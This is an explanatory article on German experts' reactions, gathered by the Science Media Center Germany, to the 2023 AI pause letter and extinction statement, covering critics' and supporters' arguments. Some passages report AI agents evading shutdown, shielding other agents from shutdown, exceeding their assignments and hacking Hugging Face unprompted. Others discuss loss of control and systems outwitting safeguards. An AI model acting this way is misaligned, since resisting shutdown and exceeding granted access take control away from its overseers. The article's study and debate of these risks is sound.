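# How German AI experts answered the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement through the Science Media Center Germany

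## The two warnings of 2023 and the Science Media Center's part in the German debate

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, two American nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In March the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Prominent researchers and executives signed each.

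The Science Media Center Germany (SMC), a non-profit newsroom in Cologne, gives journalists quick access to scientists' assessments. It collected reactions to both texts from researchers and ethicists, and returned to the subject at a press briefing in December 2023. Much of the German dispute was about which dangers deserve attention. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, disinformation, poor working conditions for the people who label training data, and market power concentrated in a few firms.

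### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The case for the pause rests largely on four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? Propaganda was already a worry with the systems of 2023, and job losses were at least a near prospect. The last two questions concern machines that nobody had built. The letter does not separate these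 risks, so the pause has to address all of them.

According to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, the first signatories included the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March. The article also reported the concerns of four AI experts whose work the letter cited, and named the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* later put the total at 31,810 signatures.

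When the letter appeared, the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, a law that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and the British government had just announced that it would avoid "heavy-handed legislation", as the German broadcaster DW reported. DW also quoted an early critic of the letter, the Swedish AI researcher Johanna Björklund, who wanted more transparency and saw no need to "pull the handbrake".

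The extinction statement followed two months later and is far shorter, at 22 words. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, printed it in full and told readers that this was the whole text. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It gives no probability or date and does not explain how AI might cause extinction.

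The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains why the statement is so short. By the count in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement itself. According to the preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and the organizers wanted to open up that discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take these risks seriously. In the precise sense of the term, each expert should know that the others are worried and know that the others know it. A short statement suits that purpose because every added detail gives somebody a reason not to sign.

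*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed four signatories first: Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its headline went beyond the signed text by placing the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which sounds like an estimate of the risk's size. The signatories had endorsed only a ranking of priorities, and a person can give a danger high priority while thinking it improbable.

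The pause letter contains a demand that specifies who should act, which systems are covered and for how long. A person may fear extinction and still reject the letter, perhaps because nobody could enforce a pause or because six months would achieve nothing. Somebody else may support it to give lawmakers time, without believing in the extinction risk. The extinction statement sets a priority but proposes no measure, so agreeing with it does not commit a signatory to a pause, a law or a research budget. It required nothing of the companies run by Altman and Hassabis, whose work the pause would have interrupted. An expert's verdict on the letter therefore does not show what that expert thinks of the statement, and counting people "for" and "against" the warnings would mix several different disagreements.

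### The Science Media Center and the Rapid Reaction

The SMC is modeled on the first Science Media Center, which opened in London in 2002. The German center followed in 2015 and was the first outside the English-speaking world. The German association of science journalists, the Wissenschaftspressekonferenz (WPK), initiated it, and the Klaus Tschira Foundation provided most of the money. According to Science Media Center Germany's *How are you financed?*, the foundation holds 90 percent of the shares and the WPK 10 percent. The foundation gave 1.5 million euros at the start, and in 2022 promised the same sum every year for five years.

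Apart from the foundation, no sponsor may contribute more than five percent of the annual budget, though project grants are exempt from the cap. The companies and institutes that support the center give far less. Science Media Center Germany's list of sponsors places the chemical company BASF, a Bayer foundation and the Max Planck Society in the range of 10,001 to 20,000 euros. This arrangement protects the newsroom well against pressure from any single company, but it leaves the center dependent on one foundation. The safeguard against that foundation's influence is the guarantee of editorial independence in the articles of association.

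A Rapid Reaction is an SMC release that collects short written statements from several experts on a current event. In *types of service*, Science Media Center Germany promises journalists "facts and arguments from different points of view" and quotations they can use. *Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the procedure. The editors follow public debate and decide when it needs scientific comment. They then ask researchers with demonstrable expertise in the matter for an assessment, drawing on contacts with more than 1,000 researchers. The center sends the statements to journalists and publishes them online. In *SMC for Researchers*, it assures contributors that their words pass an editorial review and then reach accredited journalists unaltered.

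The whole process can take less than a day, and releases produced this quickly quote only a few experts. When an American laboratory announced in December 2022 that a fusion experiment had released more energy than went into it, the SMC published comments from researchers at three German institutes on the same day. They explained that the energy balance covered only the fuel, not the whole experiment. In January 2024, the SMC published statements from five researchers one day after the farmers' week of protests began.

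Responding quickly is harder when the experts are unsure. For *Rapid reaction*, Broer (2020) spent four weeks in the newsroom in January 2020, as the first reports of COVID-19 came in, and watched the editors handle urgent requests for expertise on a virus about which science knew very little. The 2023 warnings put a similar strain on the format, made worse because no data comparable to case numbers would soon arrive to settle whether AI could end humanity.

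It is also unclear who counts as an expert on existential risk from AI. Halbach Theile (2026), who heads the SMC's editorial team, gives a rule of thumb in *Knowhow bei wissenschaftlicher Expertise* that whoever produces relevant publications will have expertise. She adds that the rule works badly for small fields and younger researchers. A professor of machine learning easily meets it, but their publications are about building learning systems, and a forecast of extinction also depends on politics, company behavior and machines that do not yet exist. Ethicists and lawyers qualify through work in their own fields, which also covers only part of the question. The 2023 dispute was partly about which discipline should judge existential risk, and an editor has to take some view on this when choosing contributors.

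Experts who comment for the Science Media Center Germany (SMC) declare possible conflicts of interest, which the center prints beside their names. *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, the SMC's page for a press briefing on language models on 23 March 2023, shows how specific these declarations can be. The roboticist Marc Toussaint of the Technical University of Berlin, a co-author of a Google language model for robots, disclosed that Google had paid his doctoral student during an internship and that he worked with Amazon on robotics unrelated to language models. The psychologist Nicole Krämer and the computational linguist Hinrich Schütze declared no conflicts. Such disclosures are useful for statements about AI because much of the research depends on a few large companies. They do not cover a researcher's intellectual stake in a field's reputation, which can influence judgment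 just as strongly.

That briefing took place one day after the date on the pause letter but was not a reaction to it, so the experts discussed what was already on their minds before the warnings shaped the debate. Toussaint expected systems that could design machines and factories. Krämer worried that human-like chatbots lead people to trust them blindly. Schütze thought that "real" AI, able to reason and to understand the physical and social world, would keep researchers busy for decades.

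A Rapid Reaction is good evidence of the arguments that qualified people make, in their own words and under their own names, but poor evidence of how opinion divides in a field. The editors ask only a few people, who are not chosen at random, and some may decline. The editors also aim for a range of views, so an even split in a release may reflect only their selection. Readers cannot assume that every release exaggerates minority views, however, because some may leave them out. Halbach Theile lists "false balance", giving a fringe position equal weight, among the quality problems that need watching, and an editor who guards against it may exclude a minority. If four of five experts in a release rejected the pause, we would learn what those four thought and why, but not how many others in the field agreed with them.

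Halbach Theile reports from research on journalism that in half of all cases, the framing of a story is fixed before the journalist contacts an expert. A reporter who already has an angle can pick the quotation that fits it from a Rapid Reaction. The parliamentary research service notes that scholars have studied whether the SMC steers science desks' choice of topics and sources.

Science Media Center Germany's *Digital and technology* listed 49 Rapid Reactions in April 2024, but web searches in several German wordings find neither the release on the pause letter nor the one on the extinction statement. It is therefore unknown who contributed to them and how many accepted or rejected each text. *Expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, from the British sister center, the Science Media Centre, is easy to find and to mistake for the German release. It opens with Noel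 Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who saw no evidence of an existential threat, but it does not show what the German experts wrote.

### The December briefing

The fullest surviving record of the SMC's part in the debate is *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (Science Media Center Germany, 2023), the transcript of a discussion held on 1 December 2023, one day after the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. The SMC had invited four researchers to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual abilities, and superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities. Interest in both had revived in November after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the company reinstated him within days, and rumors spread about Q*, an unpublished OpenAI algorithm supposedly better at mathematics.

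Bastian Zimmermann, the SMC's editor for digital topics and technology, moderated and gave each guest an opening question:

- Kristian Kersting, who heads the machine learning group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was to describe the state of research on AGI.
- Marcus Liwicki, vice-rector for AI at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, was to explain alignment.
- Jessica Heesen, who leads research on media ethics, the philosophy of technology and AI at the University of Tübingen, was to assess alignment from an ethical standpoint.
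- Holger Hoos, a professor of AI methodology at RWTH Aachen University, was to say whether research on AGI is dangerous and needs more regulation. He had signed the pause letter, as the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* notes.

Alignment is work to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with human values. Liwicki described OpenAI's approach to it in three steps. First, people mark which of a model's answers are better, and the developers train the model on this feedback. Second, the developers train AI to help people make better decisions, since human judgments can be biased. Third, AI does the research needed to improve the first two steps. Liwicki considered the first two steps already widely used. He thought automated alignment research was still closer to utopia than to practice and much harder, because a system without people in the feedback loop might drift away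 from human values.

The SMC has continued to cover the subject. Hoos spoke again at a briefing in August 2025, Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), and Kersting at one in August 2026, Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). The guests at these events spoke after the spring of 2023 and had newer systems in mind, so their remarks cannot replace the missing releases.

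Zimmermann recalled that when the open letters appeared, people "often" argued that debating "diffuse" future topics obscured the real problems of the present. He named bias, precarious conditions for data annotators and the market power of a few firms. In his view, none of these had been solved, and the firms' market power and lack of accountability had partly grown worse. But he said public debate had matured enough that people could now discuss AGI and superintelligence without having to reproach themselves for obscuring everything else.

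This is one editor's recollection from six to eight months later. Zimmermann did not say who had made the argument, or whether it came from the SMC's own contributors or the wider press, and "often" does not mean "most of the time". But he covered digital topics, so he was well placed to notice a recurring objection. His account also shows that the SMC took the objection seriously enough to explain, before any questions about superintelligence, why it was holding the briefing.

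## The critics: present harms first, and regulation instead of a pause

German critics raised four objections. One, which Zimmermann recalled, was that talk of the future obscures present problems. They also doubted that anyone could say how AI would wipe out humanity, pointed to the commercial interests behind the warnings, and thought a pause was the wrong remedy. These arguments do not depend on one another. A critic can distrust Elon Musk, for example, without taking a position on machine learning.

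The SMC's spring releases are missing, so this section takes the critics' case from what individual researchers said elsewhere in 2023 or at the SMC's briefing that December.

### A distraction from present harms

Urs Gasser, who holds a chair of public policy and technology governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), made this criticism in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interview published on 3 April, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter. He complained that the letter once again invoked the "specter" of AGI, which distracted from a careful discussion of the systems then coming onto the market. The focus on successors to GPT-4, he argued, drew attention away from ChatGPT, which already reproduced misinformation and bias on a large scale. He also thought the letter's dramatic demands distracted from existing means of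 governing AI. This last complaint should also concern readers who worry only about future harms, since neglecting those means would be a mistake in dealing with future harms too.

Heesen made the charge more political at the December briefing. According to the transcript from Science Media Center Germany, she called the alignment debate technocratic because its participants expect to settle the ethics of AI by improving machine learning. She thought that work important but too narrow, since an ethicist also has to ask whom an application benefits and whom it harms, which better training does not answer. For example, a language model that sorts job applications could do exactly what the employer wants and still treat some applicants unfairly, because what the employer wants may itself be unfair.

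She was also surprised that OpenAI's alignment work seemed unconnected to the established field of computer science that studies fairness, accountability and transparency. Kersting wanted to work on current problems at that field's conferences. He feared that people were increasingly using AGI as a smokescreen, now that the open letters had led the public to discuss AGI as seriously as climate change.

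Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethicist at the University of Stuttgart, wrote in a July 2023 column, *KI-Alarmismus zwischen Spekulation und Selbstüberhöhung*, that existential risk had come to the foreground "without this being justified on objective grounds". He called for more realism.

The charge that the letters divert attention includes the factual claim that people who hear about extinction pay less attention to bias or working conditions. None of these critics presented measurements of this effect, though other researchers have since tested for it in experiments. Zimmermann observed that the market power of a few firms had grown during 2023, but this is weak evidence of diversion. The letters may have distracted regulators from that growth, but it could just as well have happened without them.

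Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered critics who put present harms first in a Twitter thread that NPR (2023) quoted on the day the extinction statement appeared. He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization as urgent risks. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He considered it reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously.

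Hendrycks is right that the two concerns are compatible, but Gasser's complaint was about attention, and parliamentary committees have limited time. Even if a society can deal with several risks, its newspapers and ministries may not divide their time sensibly. The complaint also fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, which Gasser was discussing. The pause letter at least mentions propaganda, while the extinction statement names no present harms, so Hendrycks had to add them in his own thread.

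### No credible mechanism

Heesen made the sharpest attack on the idea of extinction itself. She took up a scenario from debates about AI in which a system told to find a remedy for lung cancer begins to kill everyone, because without people there would be no lung cancer. In the Science Media Center Germany transcript, she says it is a complete mystery to her how this is supposed to work, and she dismisses the scenario as science fiction.

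Heesen sees the real danger in humanizing AI and presenting it as a kind of monster. Earlier in the discussion she had asked why a superintelligence should be malicious. In her closing remarks she said that people equate intelligence with being human, and that a cold rationality much cleverer than their own frightens them. In *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?*, Budrich and Esser (2023) similarly observed that commentators in that year's public debate were ascribing human traits to computing capacity, mostly bad ones and above all hunger for power.

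This objection works well against stories in which a machine hates people or wants to rule them, but it doesn't apply to the lung cancer story, in which the machine does only what its user ordered. The fault is in the order, which left out a condition too obvious for anyone to mention. Heesen partly acknowledged this when she introduced the example as a case of unintended side effects.

Her question about how it would work is harder to answer. A system that searches for drugs would need some means of killing billions of people, nobody could notice in time to stop it, and every attempt to switch it off would have to fail. Neither the story nor the extinction statement explains how this could happen. Hendrycks defended the pause letter to Reuters by saying it is sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. That is a reason to look for a mechanism,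 but it doesn't describe one.

Later in the briefing, Zimmermann asked Heesen whether more caution might be wise even if the probability was low. Heesen agreed that there were risks. She said AI systems already have a certain autonomy and can get out of hand, and feedback loops can arise that nobody controls, so somebody has to set limits. She considered this a question of product safety, an old subject of engineering ethics and liability law, that had little to do with whether a machine resembles a human being. As an example, she cited surgical robots, which authorities control strictly because they could do great harm. She wanted standardized procedures before AI systems reach the market. She also wanted technologies that experts can check, though she said the public need not understand every detail, just as she did not understand the lamp on her desk.

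Heesen accepts that people can lose control of an AI system, which makes the disagreement much smaller. She rejects the apocalyptic scale and the monster imagery, and she trusts familiar institutions to deal with the rest. But product safety works best when a manufacturer can test a product for its intended use, a failure stays local, and somebody can withdraw the product afterwards. A surgical robot meets these conditions fairly well, since it operates on one patient at a time and the hospital can unplug it. A system that writes and runs programs on thousands of other people's computers may meet none of them.

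Hagendorff, who now heads a research group on AI safety in Stuttgart, has since given the best reply to the demand for a mechanism. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, the SMC asked nine researchers for their assessments, published as *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). Hagendorff described loss of control as a creeping process. In his account, people hand decisions to systems that act with digital tools and whose outputs nobody checks one by one, until people no longer have the time or the technical means to take those decisions back.

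Hagendorff pointed to experiments in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, already evade shutdown commands, protect other agents from shutdown and pursue goals beyond their assignments. The damage stays small as long as the agents have little reach, but grows with their autonomy and access rights. He cited as an example of this pattern an incident some weeks earlier, when AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without human direction.

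This account resembles Heesen's feedback loops and does not depend on an evil machine or a sudden leap in intelligence. It only partly reverses what Hagendorff wrote in 2023. He still thought a sudden takeover improbable, and he called the claim of a ten percent chance of extinction spurious precision, because no method yields such a number. But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control, and he now described how that could happen. It remains unclear whether a series of small losses would ever become irreversible for humanity as a whole. Heesen's challenge is therefore much weaker against claims about loss of control, though it still largely holds against claims about extinction.

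### Who profits from the warnings

Heesen also had a commercial explanation for the talk of superintelligence. She said the principles of AI ethics had long been known, but few people in Silicon Valley had read them. Then, in her account, OpenAI launched its own alignment project, defined the problem in machine-learning terms, imagined a malicious superintelligence and offered the tools to counter it. In the Science Media Center Germany transcript, she calls this a "super Marketinggag" (a brilliant marketing stunt) and suggests that OpenAI stood to gain authority over the debate.

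The word "alignment" helps with that, because aligning machines with human values sounds good in itself. Heesen objected that values differ between cultures and that people have to negotiate them. Making a lot of money is a value too, she said, and right-wing populists also have human values.

Kersting found it odd that Musk, who had signed the pause letter, wanted everyone to pause for six months and then suddenly had a system of his own six months later. Musk may have hoped to slow his rivals while he caught up, though Kersting did not say so. He may instead have wanted a pause, failed to get one and decided not to be left behind. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an American AI researcher, told Reuters in March that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning of propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen since he bought the platform.

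At the end of the briefing, Kersting disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, to prevent misunderstandings later. He also asked journalists not to look always to America, and argued for publicly owned open models in Europe from which companies could derive closed ones and earn money. An investor in a German competitor has some reason to describe OpenAI's rumored Q* algorithm as the next "Verkaufsschlager", or sales hit, as Kersting had done at the start. But if a financial stake were enough to dismiss Musk's warning, it would also be enough to dismiss Kersting's criticism of it. Kersting's stake is a reason to check his arguments carefully, and most of them hold up without relying on his word.

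In its introduction to the 2026 statements by Hagendorff and colleagues, the SMC's newsroom took the view that a speaker's motive does not show a claim to be false. The editors wrote that AI companies want publicity for their models and can protect themselves against the consequences of later incidents by warning early. Yet many of the risks seemed real to the editors, or at least conceivable.

Commercial interest also explains only some of the signatures. The Center for AI Safety counted philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars, economists and physicists among the signatories of the extinction statement, alongside the heads of AI laboratories. Academics have an interest in research money and attention, but few of them sell chatbots.

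This reply is weaker against Heesen's argument than against Kersting's, because Heesen's does not depend on the danger being imaginary. OpenAI could be right about the risk and still gain an unfair advantage by defining it. But Heesen was talking about OpenAI's alignment project, not the two texts from the spring. Her explanation fits the pause letter badly, because trying to stop OpenAI from training its next model would be an unlikely way to promote the company.

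### Regulation instead of a pause

Gasser acknowledged the worry behind the letter, telling TUM that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful AI systems so that they are always reliable, helpful, honest and harmless. But he said a pause would not help, because nobody could enforce one worldwide and six months would be far too short to put into effect the regulation that the letter called for. He preferred to let the technology advance step by step while developers and lawmakers adjusted the safeguards.

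In Switzerland, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich also doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, he pointed to the huge commercial and strategic interests behind AI development.

The organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, that the pause would apply only to "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4. Other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. This makes enforcement easier than Gasser suggested, because a government can monitor a handful of companies much more easily than an entire field. But Krause's difficulty remains, because each company in the pool knows what it would lose by stopping, and a company or state just outside it could use the six months to catch up.

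The objection about time is a weaker argument against pausing. If six months is too short to write and apply good rules, one could equally conclude that the pause should be longer, and the institute had asked for *at least* six months.

Gasser's program starts from tools that already existed in 2023. The AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, came with more than 400 implementation aids. The American standards agency NIST had issued a 70-page guideline on finding and managing bias. Developers were trying out Constitutional AI, a method in which a system learns principles of good conduct from people and then monitors the output of another AI. Specialized auditing organizations had also appeared. Gasser's main concern was whether anyone actually used these tools. Italy's data protection authorities had just temporarily banned ChatGPT and opened an investigation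 into its developer, which he saw as a sign of how much remained unclear.

He also wanted firm prohibitions. Because people are bad at predicting whether a technology will do good or harm, he did not expect that developers would ever be able to declare a system's effects positive and proceed. He thought a society should instead decide which applications it does not want even if they are possible, such as autonomous weapons. For everything else, he recommended risk management from development through to use, with stricter requirements where the possible damage is greater. He credited European lawmakers with taking this approach in the AI Act, whose draft included a ban on comprehensive social scoring. He suggested that the prominent signatories put pressure on the deadlocked US Congress instead of calling for a pause.

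Independent audits are central to this program. Gasser supported an inspection agency for AI and compared its work to car inspections and financial auditing. He acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because a car stays much the same between inspections while some AI systems change as people use them. He also wanted disadvantaged and underrepresented groups to take part in the discussion, since experts cannot assess every social consequence.

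He left one problem unresolved. If nobody knows how to make a very powerful system reliably harmless, an inspector may not be able to tell whether a system is harmless. This matters a great deal for loss of control, but hardly at all for bias in a hiring tool, where auditors can compare the results for different groups of applicants. Gasser's step-by-step approach also depends on people being able to repair the mistakes they learn from.

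Inspectors are also in short supply. In a 2026 SMC statement, Hagendorff said that Germany did not have a single professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and was training almost nobody who could examine models independently. He added that safety tests take time and that the technology was moving faster than the tests. Supporters of a pause had wanted to allow time for that testing. Gasser presented regulation as the alternative to a pause, but a regulator who needs years to build an inspection agency has some reason to want a pause too.

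### The political response in Germany

In April 2023 AICGS's *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (2023), from a Washington institute that studies Germany, reported that no German politicians had called for a moratorium. The governing parties' 2021 coalition treaty had named AI as a key field of the future, and a halt to development would have been hard to reconcile with that. The German debate focused on narrower questions, such as whether pupils and students should be allowed to use the new systems for homework and exams.

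One political initiative that month was closer to the critics' priorities than to the pause letter's, because it concerned a product that Germans were already using. In *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023) warned OpenAI that careless use of ChatGPT conflicted with legal rights and legitimate interests firmly established in the European order of values, and asked how transparent its algorithms were. Axel Voss was a Christian Democratic member of the European Parliament, and his co-authors were specialists in data protection law.

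Parliament and its advisers were also working on AI, though largely on their own schedules. *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* (2023) recounts that the Bundestag's office of technology assessment published a background report on text-generating AI in April, and that a public expert discussion followed soon after. The report covered the state of the technology, its uses in business, health care and law, and its effects on education and research. The German Ethics Council also published a long opinion on AI in 2023. According to the council's *Infobrief* (2023), it had deliberated for more than two years, so its work began well before ChatGPT existed and did not begin as a reply to the American warnings.

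## The supporters: why some German researchers wanted a pause or a ban

Some German researchers and professionals signed the pause letter, though German politicians did not take up its demand. The best documented of these signatories is Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University. At the SMC's briefing in December 2023, he went further than the letter and called for a ban on research that aims at AGI.

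### Reasons for signing the pause letter

In an interview with the Humboldt Foundation, Hoos said he signed because he wanted to use the pause to understand the weaknesses of existing systems and work out which rules would reduce their risks. Neither aim requires believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

The interviewer asked whether six months would be enough, given that the EU had already spent two years on its AI Act. Hoos replied that more time for debate would be better, but that holding back development for so long was unrealistic. He expected the EU to finish the act that year. He thought the call mattered because it had started a public debate about whether people really want to let this kind of technology "run wild".

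Hoos comes close to accepting Urs Gasser's objections that nobody could enforce a pause worldwide and that six months was too short. His answer was in effect that the letter had been useful even without any laboratory stopping its training. That is a fair defense of signing it, but it does not show that a pause would have worked.

Thomas Spaeing, who chaired the BvD, an association of data protection officers in German companies and public authorities, also signed. BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023), a press release of 5 April, announces his signature but mentions no resolution by the members. It is therefore good evidence of Spaeing's own view and of the association's willingness to publicize it, but not of how data protection officers in general felt about a pause.

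Spaeing complained that nobody was doing the necessary auditing, risk management or planning for society while laboratories raced to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. Much of his complaint repeats the letter, as do the measures the release then lists, including safety protocols under independent supervision, certification, the tracking of large computing capacity and a debate about liability.

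The release then gives a reason that concerns the present and is closer to the members' daily work. With standardized procedures, data protection officers could help companies use AI systems lawfully, and patients, job applicants and employees could trust that the processing of their data respected their fundamental rights. Spaeing wanted a pause so that somebody could write the rules for audits, which Gasser had offered as an alternative to a pause.

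The SMC's release on the letter was probably "Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung" (risks of current AI research), a Rapid Reaction of 3 April 2023 that appears in the reading list of Science Media Center Germany's *Regulierung von KI*, the page for a briefing on the AI Act. Its known contributors include Frank Hutter, who headed the machine learning laboratory at the University of Freiburg and whose statement is listed on Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, and Jessica Heesen, whose statement the University of Tübingen announced. Neither listing shows whether the contributor supported the pause, so Hutter and Heesen can't be counted as supporters on this evidence. The title of any SMC release on the extinction statement is unknown.

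### A European "CERN for AI"

Hoos did not think rules alone would be enough. He told the Humboldt Foundation that two American companies, Microsoft and Google, led the field more or less by themselves, and that AI was too important to leave to industry. He wanted governments to invest in AI as they had in sequencing the human genome.

Hoos named CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, as a model. He imagined a large AI center in Europe that would be open to researchers from around the world and work for the public good. He said that fairly well-developed plans existed and would cost about 10 billion euros, and that the pandemic had shown the EU could raise such sums.

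He answered doubts that Europe could still catch up by pointing to Airbus, which had drawn level with Boeing even though most experts had given it no chance. He expected public investment to produce widely available language models that could compete with ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also wanted public authorities to take charge of product safety. AI methods already help engineers check that chips and software work properly, and if AI writes code, somebody has to make sure it contains as few errors as possible.

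According to the Science Media Center Germany transcript of the December briefing, Hoos also argued that a few global companies increasingly do the leading research behind closed doors, so society may never get answers to its legitimate questions. In his view, releasing a language model as open source does not solve this, because outsiders still do not know exactly how it works, what data it learned from or how it will behave when it matters. He wanted the whole process of making a model to be transparent, which a public laboratory could offer but a six-month pause could not.

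People who had not called for a pause agreed with this part of his argument. At the Science Media Center Germany briefing on the AI Act, Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist in Tübingen, asked whether society wants large companies to control such systems, and whether it needs state systems instead. She also pointed out that Germany had no authority that could assess the technology. In September 2023 a group of Humboldt professors for AI met in Aachen and unanimously approved seven recommendations to the federal government. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *AI* lists technological independence among them, along with the substantial investment it would require.

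Hoos has a professional stake in this. By 2025 he chaired CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories (RWTH Aachen, 2025). A 10-billion-euro center would bring a great deal of money into their field. A pause would also have given Europe time to catch up, although Hoos did not give that as a reason for it.

The more serious problem is that a center built to compete with GPT-4 would intensify the race that the letter was meant to slow. By December his emphasis had shifted to smaller systems that draw better conclusions from less, but good, data, and he called the development of ChatGPT toward humanlike abilities a kind of dead end. A center for such smaller systems would fit much better with a ban on AGI research.

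### The case for a ban

In response to Zimmermann's opening question about the dangers of AGI research, Hoos said he would go out on a limb. He said that research aimed at creating AGI today "gehört verboten. Punkt." (should be banned, full stop).

He argued that society is not ready for AGI, however far off it may be. People would not be able to handle it even remotely responsibly, he said, and he took the debate at the time, among scientists as well as the public, as clear evidence of that. He saw part of the danger as already present, because people credit AI systems with abilities they lack. We tend to judge how educated people are by how well they express themselves, so ChatGPT's fluent writing leads users to assume that it can also reason. He agreed with Heesen that the right question about alignment is whose values a system should follow. He distrusted OpenAI about as much as critics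 of the pause did, and saw no sign that it was trying to draw on a broad range of values.

Hoos seems to have had a temporary ban in mind, because he spoke of what people should not do "today" or "currently". But he gave no test for when a society would be ready. The Future of Life Institute proposed one in a statement published in October 2025. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported that the statement calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence research until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and public approval. Hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Hoos would have set the limit lower, at AGI rather than superintelligence.

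His reason was that progress would probably not stop at the human level. He saw no technological reason for it to stop there and expected it to continue quickly. Chess programs, for instance, kept improving after they could beat the world champion, though chess is a much easier case because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. Marcus Liwicki said later in the briefing that a superintelligence would need far too much energy to be feasible for now. But an energy shortage would slow progress below the human level as well as above it, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at exactly that level.

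This led Hoos to the risk of losing control of AI. He argued that developers can build safeguards into a system, but that intelligence is very useful for getting around them. He remarked that Hollywood had, for once, shown fairly well how this can go wrong, but did not elaborate. A film is not evidence, and Heesen could reasonably have asked him which safeguards he meant and how a machine would defeat them. Still, the general point is sound, because designers have to foresee every way around their safeguards, while the system needs to find only one. Hoos did not yet have evidence like the experiments Thilo Hagendorff cited in 2026, in which AI agents evaded shutdown commands.

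Hoos also considered what would happen if people kept control of AGI. Elon Musk had talked about a robot that could do every human job in his factories, and Hoos asked how many people would still work there. He expected inequality, already extreme in many places, to become much worse. Some people reply that everyone could then lie on the beach while machines solve the climate problem. Hoos saw no reason to believe in that future over a darker one, given that human intelligence has itself had mixed results. Even if that future came, he thought people would miss work, because being useful through it gives them much of their sense of purpose. He added that most of the jobs people would gladly hand over to machines do not require AGI.

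This makes the case for a ban much stronger, since even perfect alignment would not help the workers in Musk's factories. But machines that do all the work need not impoverish anyone if a society shares the proceeds, and people might find purpose in something other than a job. Both outcomes depend on taxes, institutions and habits. So the argument about work depends on the claim that society is not ready, which Hoos made with conviction but supported only briefly.

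### The comparison with human cloning

Kristian Kersting first said that researchers in Germany are not allowed to pursue AGI as a goal, or at least not to achieve it, because German law forbids cloning and it makes no difference whether somebody clones biologically or with silicon circuits. He called this his premise and wanted to know what lawyers thought of it. They would probably be skeptical, because a clone is a genetic copy of a particular organism, and a machine that can do everything people can do need not be a copy of anyone.

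When journalists asked how a ban could work, Hoos pointed to human cloning, which he said is outlawed and frowned upon. Nobody in Germany would get funding for it or a job at a public institution doing it, he said, and presumably no German biotechnology company would hire anyone to do it either. He thought the same could in principle apply to research aimed at AGI.

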